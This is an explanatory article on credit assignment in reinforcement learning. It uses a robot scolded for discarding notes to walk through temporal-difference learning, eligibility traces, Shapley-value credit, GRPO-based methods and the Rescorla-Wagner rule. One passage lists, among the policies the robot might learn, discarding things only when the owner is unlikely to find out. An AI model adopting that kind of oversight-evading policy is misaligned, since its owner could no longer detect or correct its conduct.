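# Learning values from approval and disapproval: how feedback is traced to its causes

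## What a reprimand leaves the learner to work out

To learn from a scolding, an animal, person or machine has to connect it to something it did, and the person scolding often doesn't say what that was. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrate the difficulty with a dog. Its owner comes home, finds a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to work out which of the many things it did that day brought on the reprimand. It may have made the mess hours ago. More recently, it slept on the sofa and ran to the door when the key turned, and the words "bad dog" don't rule out either of these as the cause.

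An earlier edition of the same textbook uses the example of a robot to introduce *Reinforcement Learning*, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward and punishment. The robot has to work out from these what it should do. Suppose such a robot works in someone's house. One day it dusts a shelf, throws away some handwritten notes from its owner's desk, waters the plants, vacuums and closes the blinds. In the evening the owner comes home, sees the empty desk and scolds the robot, because she needed those notes. In the simplest version, she says only "that was bad".

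### The basic terms

The robot is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions and changes its choices based on the results. Dogs, children and language models (programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) are agents too. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The robot's policy that day evidently included something like "loose paper goes in the bin".

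A *feature* is a property of a situation or an action that the learner can represent, such as "on the desk" or "handwritten". The learner cannot attribute a reprimand to a property it cannot represent. Poole and Mackworth describe a small computer game in which monsters damage the agent and a repair station fixes it. Four facts define the agent's situation: its two coordinates, whether it is damaged, and where the prize is. These combine into 250 possible states, but the agent starts with only the number of states and no information that half of them share the property "damaged". Visiting the repair station therefore looks useless until the agent happens to discover its benefit while seeking prizes. Similarly, a robot whose camera cannot distinguish handwriting from print may learn to spare particular sheets of paper, but it cannot attribute a reprimand to the feature "handwritten".

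A *reward* is a number, positive or negative, that a learning rule uses to make behaviour more or less likely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) adopts the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to learn the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A *reprimand* is a signal of disapproval from a person. The designer of a robot chooses how it learns from reprimands. The simplest option is to turn each one into a reward of, say, −1, which is why rewards and reprimands are easily confused. Another option is to have the robot treat a reprimand as evidence about what its owner wants.

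A *value estimate* is the learner's prediction of the reward that will follow a situation or an action. After the scolding, the robot's estimate for throwing away paper from the desk may well drop. Its *values*, by contrast, are what it weighs for or against an action across situations, including those in which nobody has ever praised or scolded it. A robot with a lower estimate for this desk may leave the desk alone from now on and still have no value that counts against throwing away a letter in the hall.

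### Reprimands, losses and instructions

A *loss* is a bad outcome that follows from what happened, whether or not anyone judges it. The monsters in the game inflict losses, and so does a hot stove. The robot would suffer one if it let its battery run flat halfway through the vacuuming. An agent learns from a loss only if something in the agent registers it.

A robot can cause a loss without being reprimanded, and it can be reprimanded for a loss it didn't cause. If the owner had never noticed the empty desk, the notes would still be gone, but she wouldn't have scolded the robot. She might also scold it for throwing away notes that she had left at the office. A reprimand depends on what a person has noticed, what she believes and what she cares about. It also comes only once she finds out, which may be long after the robot threw the notes away.

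A learner can't tell from a loss or a bare reprimand what to do instead. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with 2024 Turing Award recipients Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, Sutton calls this sort of feedback evaluative and contrasts it with instructive feedback. With evaluative feedback, the system gets only a reward or a penalty. An instruction ("leave my desk alone") names the behaviour the owner wants. A demonstration gives the robot an example to copy, as when she puts her loose notes in a drawer while it watches. Real scoldings often combine disapproval with instruction, as in "Don't throw my notes away."

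Even if the robot knew for certain that the notes were the trouble, it could not tell from the bare version whether she would have been pleased if it had left them where they lay, stacked them, or asked. The online essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* treats this as a basic difference between learning to predict and learning to act. Someone learning to predict the weather sees what the weather turns out to be and can shift the next forecast towards it, but someone learning to act gets feedback only on the action taken and never sees what the alternatives would have brought.

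### Minsky's credit-assignment problem

Evaluation has the advantage that a trainer can give it without knowing how to solve the problem. As Minsky (1961) pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the trainer only has to detect success, failure or relative improvement. The learner must then work out which of its decisions led to the result, a task Minsky called the credit-assignment problem in the same paper.

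In a complex game such as chess or checkers, the player knows whether it has won or lost, but must decide how to divide the credit among the vast number of internal decisions behind the result. Minsky used this example to describe what he called the credit-assignment problem. The term now covers blame as well, and Poole and Mackworth also call it the "blame attribution problem." *Credit assignment* is the task of working out how much each earlier action or feature contributed to an outcome, good or bad.

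Minsky asked whether, in a task involving a million decisions, each decision could receive one-millionth of the credit. Some machines of the time divided credit this way, and it worked because the connections they adjusted were sufficiently independent of one another, but he thought their problem-solving ability was correspondingly weak.

Minsky gave the cautionary example of a program by Friedberg that was supposed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to appear again in the same place. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took on the order of a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed much of the trouble to credit assignment. An instruction does useful work only in combination with others, so the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions,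 but Friedberg's scheme assigned it to each instruction separately.

The same can happen with chores. The owner may not mind the robot watering the plants or closing the blinds, but still object when it waters the plants and then closes the blinds, leaving them wet in the dark. A robot that assigns blame to each chore separately cannot represent an objection to the combination.

Minsky also quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw", applied to a whole game, gave a learner enough information to learn anything in the time available. Newell proposed breaking the problem into components so that the learner could get feedback on subgoals. The owner could do something similar by checking on the robot after each chore, but one reason to have a household robot is to avoid that kind of supervision.

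Credit still has no agreed mathematical definition after more than sixty years of work. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen recent paraphrases of Minsky's question and find that they share an informal idea of credit, but that its mathematical nature remains "poorly understood and defined". They define the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much influence an action has over an outcome. They set aside the related problems of working out which of the many adjustable numbers inside a neural network deserves the credit and which of several agents does.

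*The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment much more broadly, as any case of turning feedback into improvements in strategy. On that definition, voters who judge a government on its record are assigning credit, and so is a company deciding whom to dismiss after a bad year. The company has an advantage over the robot because its managers have a model of how the result came about. When profits fall, they can usually see whether sales dropped or costs rose, and they know enough about their production line to look in roughly the right place. They may also recognise that the whole economy is doing badly, so the figures are weak evidence about their strategy. A robot that understood what people use notes for would likewise suspect the bin before the blinds, even after a single scolding.

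### The four questions that one scolding leaves open

The robot has to work out which earlier behavior the owner had in mind. It could be any of the five things the robot did, a combination of them, or something it failed to do, such as bringing in the post. Researchers have developed methods for tracing feedback to earlier behavior. Suppose one of these methods works, and the robot correctly concludes that the reprimand was for throwing away the notes.

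The robot still has to find out why throwing the notes away was wrong. The notes were handwritten, were made of paper, lay on the desk and belonged to the owner, and the robot threw them away without asking. All of these features were present, so this one occasion gives no reason to blame one over another. Dividing blame among features is a separate problem from dividing it among actions, and a robot can easily identify the right action but blame the wrong feature, for instance by concluding that desks are off limits.

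The robot also has to work out what the owner meant by the scolding. She may have been grading the act, forbidding it in future, or venting over a lost afternoon's work while accepting that the robot couldn't have known the notes were important. The right response differs between these cases, but a designer who records the scolding as −1 loses the information needed to distinguish them.

The robot also has to work out how the scolding applies next week, when it finds a printed receipt on the kitchen table and a child's drawing on the floor. It could keep away from the desk, keep everything handwritten, ask before destroying anything its owner cannot replace, or throw things away only when she is unlikely to find out. Any of these policies could prevent a repeat of that evening, but they lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere. The owner would presumably prefer the robot to ask. If she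 judges only by whether she has to scold it again about her desk, though, she may not be able to tell which policy it has learned.

### Sparse feedback and delayed feedback

The robot will find it hard to trace the owner's remark to its cause for two reasons. Feedback is *sparse* when there are few judgements for many actions, and the owner made only one remark about a whole day. Feedback is *delayed* when time passes between an action and the judgement on it, and the robot had done three more chores by the time she spoke.

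Sparse feedback and delayed feedback can occur separately. An owner who comments about once a month, but always on the spot, gives sparse feedback with no delay. The robot can usually tell which action she means, but it gets no feedback on most of what it does. An owner who leaves a sheet every evening with a separate mark for each chore gives delayed feedback that is not sparse. That robot can connect each mark to what it did, provided it remembers.

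Researchers use the terms "delayed reward" and "sparse reward" inconsistently. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that "delayed reward" is used for two different problems. In the first, such as chess, it is hard to say what each move is worth, so designers give a single reward of 0 or 1 for the result of the game. The paper calls this sparse reward. In the second, each step has its own well-defined reward, which the agent receives some steps later. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses "delayed" for rewards that come only at the end of an episode (one complete game or run), as in the chess example, and "sparse" for rewards that come late but before the end. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) measures delay as the number of steps between an action and its reward, and notes that people often call the resulting problem one of sparse rewards.

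Confusing the two difficulties matters because they do different amounts of damage. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* reports that collecting well-defined rewards late usually slows learning without affecting how good the agent eventually gets. That should reassure the owner with the sheet of marks, but it is less reassuring in the case of the robot with one unexplained scolding, where it is unclear which step the judgement belongs to.

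*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) explains that when rewards become rarer, an agent takes longer to come across one and then needs more repetitions to determine which actions were responsible for it. One of its examples is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first room offers 100 points for picking up a key, 300 for leaving the room and nothing for anything else. In one sense there is no delay, since the player gets the points for the key immediately on taking it, but none of the actions needed to reach the key were rewarded when the player took them. Sparse feedback tends to create delay in this way, because the few judgements the learner receives also have to serve as feedback on everything that led up to them. This is probably part of why people confuse sparse feedback with delayed feedback.

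The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models, which developers often train on people's judgements of their answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these judgements are typically sparse, since they arrive only at the end of a sequence of text. It suggests that the method still works so well because human feedback, though rare, is very informative and accurate. That is plausible for a single answer that a person can read in full, but less obviously true of a long task in which the person sees only the result.

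Language models are now often given long tasks with little feedback. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes runs of 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a call to the model and an interaction with its environment. The only feedback may be whether the task succeeded, and the learner then has to work out which words, reasoning steps or uses of a tool were responsible. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still describes this as a central challenge, particularly for decisions made far from the end. Its method for judging intermediate steps improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points on five benchmarks, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

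## Which earlier action was responsible

The simplest way to learn from a single verdict on a long series of actions is to apply it to all of them. If the owner scolds the robot, it becomes a little less likely to repeat each chore it did that day. This method is crude, but it works given enough runs, and developers train language models in much the same way.

### Giving every action the whole outcome

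One widely used version is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The developer has a model answer the same question several times, scores each answer and compares it with the group's average. Suppose four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the right answers are 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Developers often divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5 here, which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each result is the answer's *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the model's typical attempt. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division, so its method would give +0.5 for the right answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones.

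Training then makes each token (a word or piece of a word) more or less likely according to its answer's advantage, which is the same for every token in that answer. Jung and colleagues point out that this can reinforce mistakes in successful runs and penalise useful progress in failed ones. If a wrong answer has nine good steps and one bad one, all ten get −1. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

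The method works because the errors cancel. Suppose the robot runs the same day four times in a simulator. It waters the plants in every run but throws the notes away only in the second and third, and the simulated owner scolds it after those two. Each action scores −1 in a run that ends in scolding and +1 in a run that doesn't. Watering then scores +1, −1, −1 and +1, for a total of 0, while throwing the notes away totals −2. With so few runs, a harmless action can also get a low total by coincidence. If the robot happened to vacuum only in the second and third runs, vacuuming would total −2 as well. More runs would separate the two actions, provided the robot sometimes throws notes away without vacuuming.

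The owner of a real robot won't live through the same day four times, so the robot has to infer what it can from a single scolding.

### Passing blame back through time

*Temporal-difference learning* allows the robot to learn something from a single day. The robot keeps a value estimate, or prediction of reward, for each chore. When it moves on to the next chore, it compares the new prediction with the old one. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

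δ = r + γV(next chore) − V(this chore)

Here r is any reward that arrives just after the chore, V is the value estimate, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. There is little reason to discount within one day, so we set γ to 1. After the last chore, the next V is 0 because no chore follows.

In the most basic version, the robot revises only the estimate for the chore it has just finished, by a fraction α (the learning rate) of the error. If the robot repeats its routine every day and the owner scolds it every evening, blame moves back one chore a day. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first scolding lowers the estimate for closing the blinds by 0.1. The next day, the estimate for vacuuming falls by 0.01 because the chore that follows it now has an estimate of −0.1. The estimate for throwing away the notes first falls on the fourth day, by 0.0001.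 Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, note that the number of episodes this takes grows in proportion to their length.

An *eligibility trace* speeds things up. It is a number attached to each chore that records how recently the robot did it. With every new chore the robot shrinks all the existing traces and adds 1 to the trace of the chore it is doing:

e(c) ← γλe(c), plus 1 if c is the current chore

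The number λ, also between 0 and 1, is the trace decay. Whenever there is an error, the robot revises all its estimates at once, each in proportion to its trace:

V(c) ← V(c) + αδe(c)

In this example, the trace decay is 0.8, the learning rate is 0.1 and all estimates start at zero. Nothing happens during the day to change the robot's predictions, so every error is 0 until the evening. Then the reprimand arrives, and the error is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1.

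| Chore, from last to first | Trace when the owner speaks | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the blinds | 1.000 | −0.100 |
| Vacuuming | 0.800 | −0.080 |
| Watering the plants | 0.640 | −0.064 |
| Throwing away the notes | 0.512 | −0.051 |
| Dusting the shelf | 0.410 | −0.041 |

Closing the blinds now gets about twice as much blame as throwing away the notes, only because the robot closed the blinds later. A designer could set the trace decay to 1 so that traces never fade, but every chore would then get −0.1, which is the same as giving every action the whole outcome again.

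Recency is a reasonable guide if consequences usually follow quickly. It suits a trainer who watches the agent and comments within seconds, although the designer still has to allow for human reaction time, as in TAMER, a system for training agents with live human feedback. Recency is a poor guide to the robot's evening. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022), a master's thesis, gives two more cases in which it misleads. If every action in a sequence was necessary for the result, they all deserve equal credit, however early they came. And if one wrong move ruins a task that needs precision, the correct moves before it get blamed too.

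Later days can correct the robot's mistake, as long as they differ from the first. Suppose that the next day it only dusts the shelf and then throws away some more of her notes, and the owner scolds it again. On the third day it dusts, waters the plants, vacuums and closes the blinds but leaves her notes alone, and she says nothing. Applying the same rule gives these estimates:

| Chore | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 |
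|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing away notes | −0.051 | −0.146 | −0.146 |
| Dusting the shelf | −0.041 | −0.118 | −0.110 |
| Closing the blinds | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.090 |
| Vacuuming | −0.080 | −0.080 | −0.074 |
| Watering the plants | −0.064 | −0.064 | −0.061 |

Throwing away notes now has the worst estimate. Dusting has the second worst, because the robot happened to do it just before the second offence. On the third day, the robot predicted disapproval but received none, so its estimates for the four chores it did that day rose slightly. But the owner lost a second set of notes in the process. If the robot had instead repeated its full routine and the owner had scolded it every evening, all five estimates would have drifted towards −1, and the robot could not have told which chore was the problem.

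An action can have an accurate, low value estimate without having caused the bad outcome. Suppose that the robot's estimates take into account whether there are notes in the bin. Its estimate for vacuuming with notes in the bin will correctly end up near −1, because a scolding is on its way, even though vacuuming did nothing to cause it. The robot would find the responsible action by looking for the point at which its prediction dropped, which is when it threw the notes away. This is why many methods use the advantage of an action, which is the estimate for that action minus the estimate for the situation in which the agent took it. Once the notes are in the bin, the robot will be scolded whether it vacuums or not, so vacuuming has an advantage of zero.

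### Replaying the day with one action changed

The most direct way to find out whether an action mattered is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This is called *counterfactual* credit. If the robot had left the notes where they were, the owner would have said nothing, so throwing them away made a difference of −1. If it had left the blinds open, she would have scolded it anyway, so closing them made no difference. The time between each action and the scolding doesn't affect this credit.

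To do this, the robot needs a simulator or a good model of the house and its owner. It also has to control for luck. If the owner scolds more readily after a bad day at work, she might not scold the robot in a replay where she had a good day, for reasons unrelated to the blinds. Li and colleagues handle this with a *structural causal model*, which separates the agent's choices from the random events around them. They reuse the original random events where the replay matches the original run and draw new ones where it differs.

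Changing one action at a time can still assign too much or too little blame when actions affect the outcome together. The owner in the earlier example objects only when the robot waters the plants and then closes the blinds. Changing either chore would have prevented the scolding, so each gets the full −1, and the blame totals −2 for a reprimand of −1. Now suppose the robot spilled water on the notes and then threw them away. Either action alone would have ruined them, so changing only one would have made no difference, and neither gets any blame.

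The *Shapley value*, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, deals with both cases. One replaces the agent's actions with alternatives one after another, notes how much the outcome changes as each is replaced, and averages over every possible order. For an episode with T actions, the credit of action i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {i}) − f(Z) ]

The sum runs over every set Z of the other actions, |Z| is the number of actions in Z, and f(Z) is the original outcome minus the outcome with the actions in Z replaced. With the plants and the blinds, the chore replaced first accounts for the whole −1, and replacing the other adds nothing. Each chore comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −0.5. With the soaked and discarded notes, each action also gets −0.5, because the second replacement always accounts for the whole −1. In both cases the shares add up to the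 reprimand's −1.

Replaying every set of actions is impractical for long episodes because the number of sets doubles with each added action. Five chores give 32 sets, and an episode of 100 actions gives more than 10³⁰. Li and colleagues therefore replay only a random sample of sets and use each replay to update the credit of every action at once.

Li and colleagues tested their method on small artificial problems that make particular difficulties easy to see. In one, the agent makes about a hundred choices, only two of which can matter. Its first choice leads either to a branch where its final choice decides whether it gets a reward, or to one where the reward depends on a coin toss. Without further noise, several older methods did at least as well as theirs. When the rewards were very noisy, theirs did best, and two standard methods that rely on the returns themselves failed. Their method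 used one replay per episode, which doubled the simulation per episode, but it learned in at most a quarter as many episodes.

Another test used a chain of up to 25 correct moves, with a reward only at the end and a tempting shortcut at every step. All the older methods failed by 15 moves. The new one worked on longer chains, though it got worse as they grew and needed a special way of choosing which past experience to study. It also used 16 replays per episode, and Li and colleagues found no saving once they counted all the simulation. This is promising evidence that counterfactual credit can find the right action, but the environments were tiny and the agent could simulate them perfectly, which a household robot cannot do with its owner.

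How much credit or blame an action gets also depends on what it is compared with. Li and colleagues show this with a small maze in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. Every step gets roughly equal credit when the comparison is an agent that moves at random. If the comparison is instead an agent that heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them too.

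During training, the method compares each action with what the agent would usually do under its own policy. This could be a problem for the robot. If its policy is always to throw away loose paper, it will throw the notes away again in every replay, and the action will get no blame. The owner is presumably comparing it with a robot that leaves her notes alone.

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, also reasons backwards from the result, but without a replay. It compares how likely the agent was to take an action with how likely that action looks once the outcome is known. Suppose the robot throws notes away on half of all days but closes the blinds every day. Knowing that the owner scolded it raises the probability that it threw notes away from 50% to 100%, but leaves the probability that it closed the blinds at 100%. The estimates depend on the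 agent's policy, and Schubert found that they had trouble keeping up as the policy changed during learning. They did better when Schubert told the learner in advance which parts of the situation could affect which others.

### Dividing approval among the parts of an answer

Shapley values are easier to apply to language models than to robots, because a program can delete part of a text more easily than a robot can repeat its earlier actions. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgements to predict how much people would approve of an answer. The reward model normally gives one score to the whole answer. *SCAR* splits the answer into words, phrases or sentences, blanks out different combinations of them and has the reward model score what remains. It then uses these scores to calculate a Shapley value for each part. A part can get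 negative credit, as the words "disturbing to sit through" can in a favourable film review.

The researchers trained models on three tasks and compared them with models trained the ordinary way, which get the whole score at the end. The average score rose from 6.86 to 9.27 for writing positive film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries, and from 6.93 to 7.31 for following instructions. Spreading the score evenly over the answer raised the average slightly on the first two tasks (to 7.73 and 1.68) but lowered it on the third (to 6.17), so where the credit goes seems to matter, not only how much there is.

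These scores come from the same kind of automatic judge that trained the models, and could overstate the method's benefit, so Cao and colleagues also had other language models compare answers side by side. Those models preferred the method's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. The improvement is real but more modest than the rise from 1.60 to 4.35 might lead readers to expect.

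The number of scorings needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of parts. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that groups neighbouring parts, so the number of scorings grows with the square of the number of parts instead. Dividing credit among single tokens still gave less improvement per hour of computing than a method that needs less computation and takes credit from the reward model's attention weights. Dividing credit among phrases gave more improvement per hour than either, although that comparison used one run of each method.

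The approach relies on the reward model giving sensible scores to texts with parts missing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work for maths problems where a rule checks only the final answer.

### Testing one decision with fresh attempts

For long tasks with many steps, Jung and colleagues replay only the part that looks important. They let a model attempt a task eight times. If some but fewer than half of the attempts succeed, they give a second language model one successful attempt and the failures, and ask it which short stretch of up to four turns made the difference. To test its suggestion, they restart the task from just before the stretch and from just after it, and let the first model finish eight times from each point.

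If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts from the earlier point and six of eight from the later one, the stretch between them seems to have raised its chance of success by 0.5. The method adds this figure to the advantage of the tokens in that stretch. All other tokens keep the advantage they share under GRPO.

Jung and colleagues tested this on a text-based household simulator, a simulated online shop and a set of questions that require searching. Average performance rose from 54.07% to 59.43% with the smaller of two models, and from 60.12% to 64.40% with the larger. Giving ordinary GRPO the same number of extra attempts didn't help (53.60% and 59.79%), so the gain came from using the attempts to test particular decisions. On the search questions, stretches picked by a language model passed the test 58.5% to 72.4% of the time, compared with 19.5% for randomly chosen stretches.

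The method needs fairly little extra computation. With the larger model, training generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO in the household simulator, 11.6% more in the shop and 16.8% more on the search questions. Another method, which tests several points in every successful attempt, generated about 78% more in the household simulator. Jung and colleagues also paid between 4 and 11 US cents per training step for the second model.

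With only eight attempts from each point, the two counts will commonly differ by one or two even if the stretch makes no difference and the model succeeds about half the time. The method rewards positive differences and ignores negative ones, so some useless stretches will get a bonus by luck. It also never adds blame. The same test could in principle be used to find blame on the robot's bad day, starting once from just before it picked up the notes and once from just after it binned them, but Jung and colleagues look for pivotal decisions only in attempts that succeeded.

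### Why more frequent feedback may not help

All this effort would still be necessary if feedback were frequent. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) give a simple argument for this in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. If we add the same positive constant to the reward at every step of any task with sparse rewards, the agent gets feedback all the time, but the best policy stays the same and is no easier to find. An owner who says "thank you" after every chore, including the one that destroyed her notes, would give the robot this kind of feedback.

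What matters, they argue, is how much the agent's actions tell one about the rewards that follow. They measure this as the mutual information between actions and later returns, given the situation:

I(A; Z | S)

Here A is the action, Z the total reward from then on, and S the situation. A task is *information-sparse* if this quantity is close to zero for every policy the agent might start with. Suppose the owner scolds the robot in the evening exactly when it has thrown notes away that day. If the robot throws them away on half of all days, its decision carries one bit of information about whether it will be scolded. If it does so on one day in a hundred, the figure falls to about 0.08 bits, and if it does so every day, the figure is zero. Even perfectly reliable feedback can therefore teach the robot very little if it almost always does the same thing.

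Well-chosen extra feedback helps. Arumugam and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a large grid towards a goal. If the agent gets a reward only on arrival, almost everything it does at first leads to the same return of zero. If it also gets a reward that depends on its distance from the goal, nearly every move visibly changes the return. Their paper offers a way to describe the difficulty but leaves open how a learning method should use that description.

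### Whether feedback on each step is necessary

An agent could in principle learn without judgements of the individual steps if one verdict at the end contains enough information. Experimental evidence suggests that such judgements help. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for instance, reward models trained on judgements of each step were better at picking out correct maths solutions than reward models trained on outcomes. This evidence doesn't show whether outcomes lack the necessary information or current methods use it poorly.

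In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) support the second view, with some conditions. They consider a learner that has records of many episodes but only the total reward for each. The learner uses ordinary least-squares regression to assign a reward to every combination of situation and action, so that the rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to its total. If the owner gave the robot one mark each evening, the robot could work out what each chore contributed by comparing days with and without that chore.

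This would take an enormous number of days if the robot could judge a routine only after trying the whole of it. Suppose that a day consists of twenty choices between two options, and the robot has been tossing a coin for each. It has made any particular choice on about half of its days, but it has followed any particular complete routine on only about one day in a million.

Jia and colleagues prove that it needn't have tried the whole routine. It is enough for its past days to cover the individual choices, in the situations where they come up. The error in judging a new policy is then at most of the order of

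H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C is the largest factor by which the new policy makes some choice more often than the old one did, which is 2 in the coin-tossing example, and δ here is the probability that the bound fails. Under this bound, the number of episodes needed can grow with the cube of the number of steps. That could still be a lot of evenings, but it is far better than exponential growth.

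The proof assumes that each step's reward depends only on the current situation and action. So a robot could learn that the owner objects to closing the blinds when the plants are wet only if its description of the situation included whether they were wet.

The theorem has a more serious limitation for language models. A model normally chooses each token based on all the text before it, so data that covers the last choice must cover practically the whole answer. Jia and colleagues point this out in discussing direct preference optimization, a popular way to train models on people's preferences. Individual choices in that setting are no easier to cover than whole answers, so the theorem is much weaker there and gives less reason to abandon step-by-step feedback for language models than the general result might suggest.

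To reward individual steps, many developers let a model finish a task repeatedly from some intermediate point and use the success rate as the reward for the step that led there. Jia and colleagues also prove that this can produce a worse policy, whereas rewarding each step by its advantage preserves the best one. A high success rate may only mean that the model was already in a good position before the step. This supports Jung and colleagues' decision to take the difference between two points.

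### Disapproval that comes before the harm

Other people can change when a learner receives feedback. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) simulated a group of agents that foraged for berries and learned by reinforcement. One kind of berry was poisonous, but it harmed the agents only later, so they had trouble connecting the harm to the berry. In some versions, eating it was also taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who did. The agents learned to avoid the berry better when it was taboo.

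Eligibility traces show why this should help. If, for illustration, the trace decay is 0.8 and the harm from eating a berry comes twenty actions later, the trace of eating it has shrunk to about 0.01 by then. If another agent objects one action after the berry is eaten, the trace is still 0.8, so a punishment of the same size as the harm changes the estimate about seventy times as much as the harm would. The owner could get the same benefit, and keep her notes, by working at her desk and objecting when the robot reaches for them.

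This depends on somebody knowing what to punish. Köster and colleagues also added a taboo on a harmless berry and were surprised to find that the group did even better. They attributed this to the extra practice the agents got in enforcing rules. An individual agent, though, can trace each punishment to exactly the right action, eating that berry, and still not learn from the punishment which of the two berries is poisonous.

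## Which feature of the situation was responsible

Once the robot has traced the scolding to throwing away the notes, it still has to divide the blame among features such as the handwriting and the desk. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly through *Pavlovian conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event, such as a tone, signals another, such as food or an electric shock. The most influential account is Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972). Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe uses well beyond animal learning, including in social psychology and the study of how people judge correlations.

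### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The learner keeps an estimate for each feature and predicts the outcome by adding up the estimates for all the features present. It then corrects each of those estimates by a fraction of the error in the total:

ΔV(feature) = α × (r − V_total)

Here r is the outcome, V_total is the summed prediction and α is the learning rate. Estimates for absent features don't change. Psychologists usually write the outcome as λ, but λ is also the symbol for trace decay, so r is clearer, as used by Braun (2020) in *Lecture 9*.

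Suppose the robot clears away paper in the evenings while its owner is at home. On three evenings it throws away notes from her desk, and she scolds it each time. The robot represents three features, "handwritten", "on the desk" and "evening". Its learning rate is 0.2, and a reprimand counts as −1. On the first evening it predicts 0, so the error is −1 and its estimate for each feature falls by 0.2. On the second, the three estimates add up to a prediction of −0.6, so the error is −0.4 and each estimate falls by another 0.08. On the third, the error is −0.16.

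If this continued, each estimate would approach −1/3. Together, the three would then predict the whole reprimand, so further identical reprimands would not change the estimates.

Suppose that on the fourth evening the robot throws away only printed flyers from the desk, and the owner says nothing. "On the desk" and "evening" are present, and their estimates add up to a prediction of −0.624. The outcome is 0, so the error is +0.624 and both estimates rise by about 0.125. The estimate for "handwritten" doesn't change because that feature is absent. From then on, evenings with notes and a reprimand alternate with quiet evenings.

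| | Handwritten | On the desk | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 reprimand | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| After 2 reprimands | −0.280 | −0.280 | −0.280 |
| After 3 reprimands | −0.312 | −0.312 | −0.312 |
| After the first quiet evening | −0.312 | −0.187 | −0.187 |
| After the fourth reprimand | −0.375 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| After 13 reprimands and 11 quiet evenings | −0.778 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
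| After 23 reprimands and 21 quiet evenings | −0.930 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

Blame moves to "handwritten" because the quiet evenings keep reducing the blame on the other two features, which leaves more of each new reprimand unexplained. This works only if the reprimands continue. If the robot had only quiet evenings after the third reprimand, "on the desk" and "evening" would return to 0, but "handwritten" would stay at −0.312. The rule eventually gets the right answer, but 23 sets of notes are lost first.

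Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call the shared prediction by far the most important part of the theory. Earlier theories compared the outcome with each feature's own estimate. Under that rule, each of the robot's three estimates would reach −0.488 after three reprimands and eventually −1, as if each feature were fully to blame.

The result also depends on which features the robot can represent. Suppose it has a fourth feature, "printed", which is present only on the quiet evenings. The robot expects a reprimand on those evenings and gets none, so "printed" acquires a positive estimate. Psychologists call such a feature a *conditioned inhibitor*, and Pearce and Bouton count explaining it among the rule's successes. If the two kinds of evening alternate, the estimates settle at −0.6 for "handwritten", −0.2 each for "on the desk" and "evening", and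 +0.4 for "printed". These estimates predict the outcome of both kinds of evening perfectly, but they also lead the robot to expect mild approval for throwing away printed paper in the hall in the morning, even if that paper is the owner's passport application.

### Overshadowing

If "handwritten" had been the only feature present, its estimate would have approached −1. It stops at −1/3 instead because two other features were present. Learning less about a feature because another was present at the same time is called *overshadowing*.

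The shares need not be equal. A more noticeable feature has a higher learning rate, and when all the features always occur together, their final shares are proportional to their rates. If the robot's camera has trouble detecting handwriting, the rate for "handwritten" might be 0.05, compared with 0.2 each for the desk and the time of day. "Handwritten" then ends up with −0.11 and each of the others with −0.44. Reward models for language models have a similar weakness when an easily detected property accompanies the one people care about.

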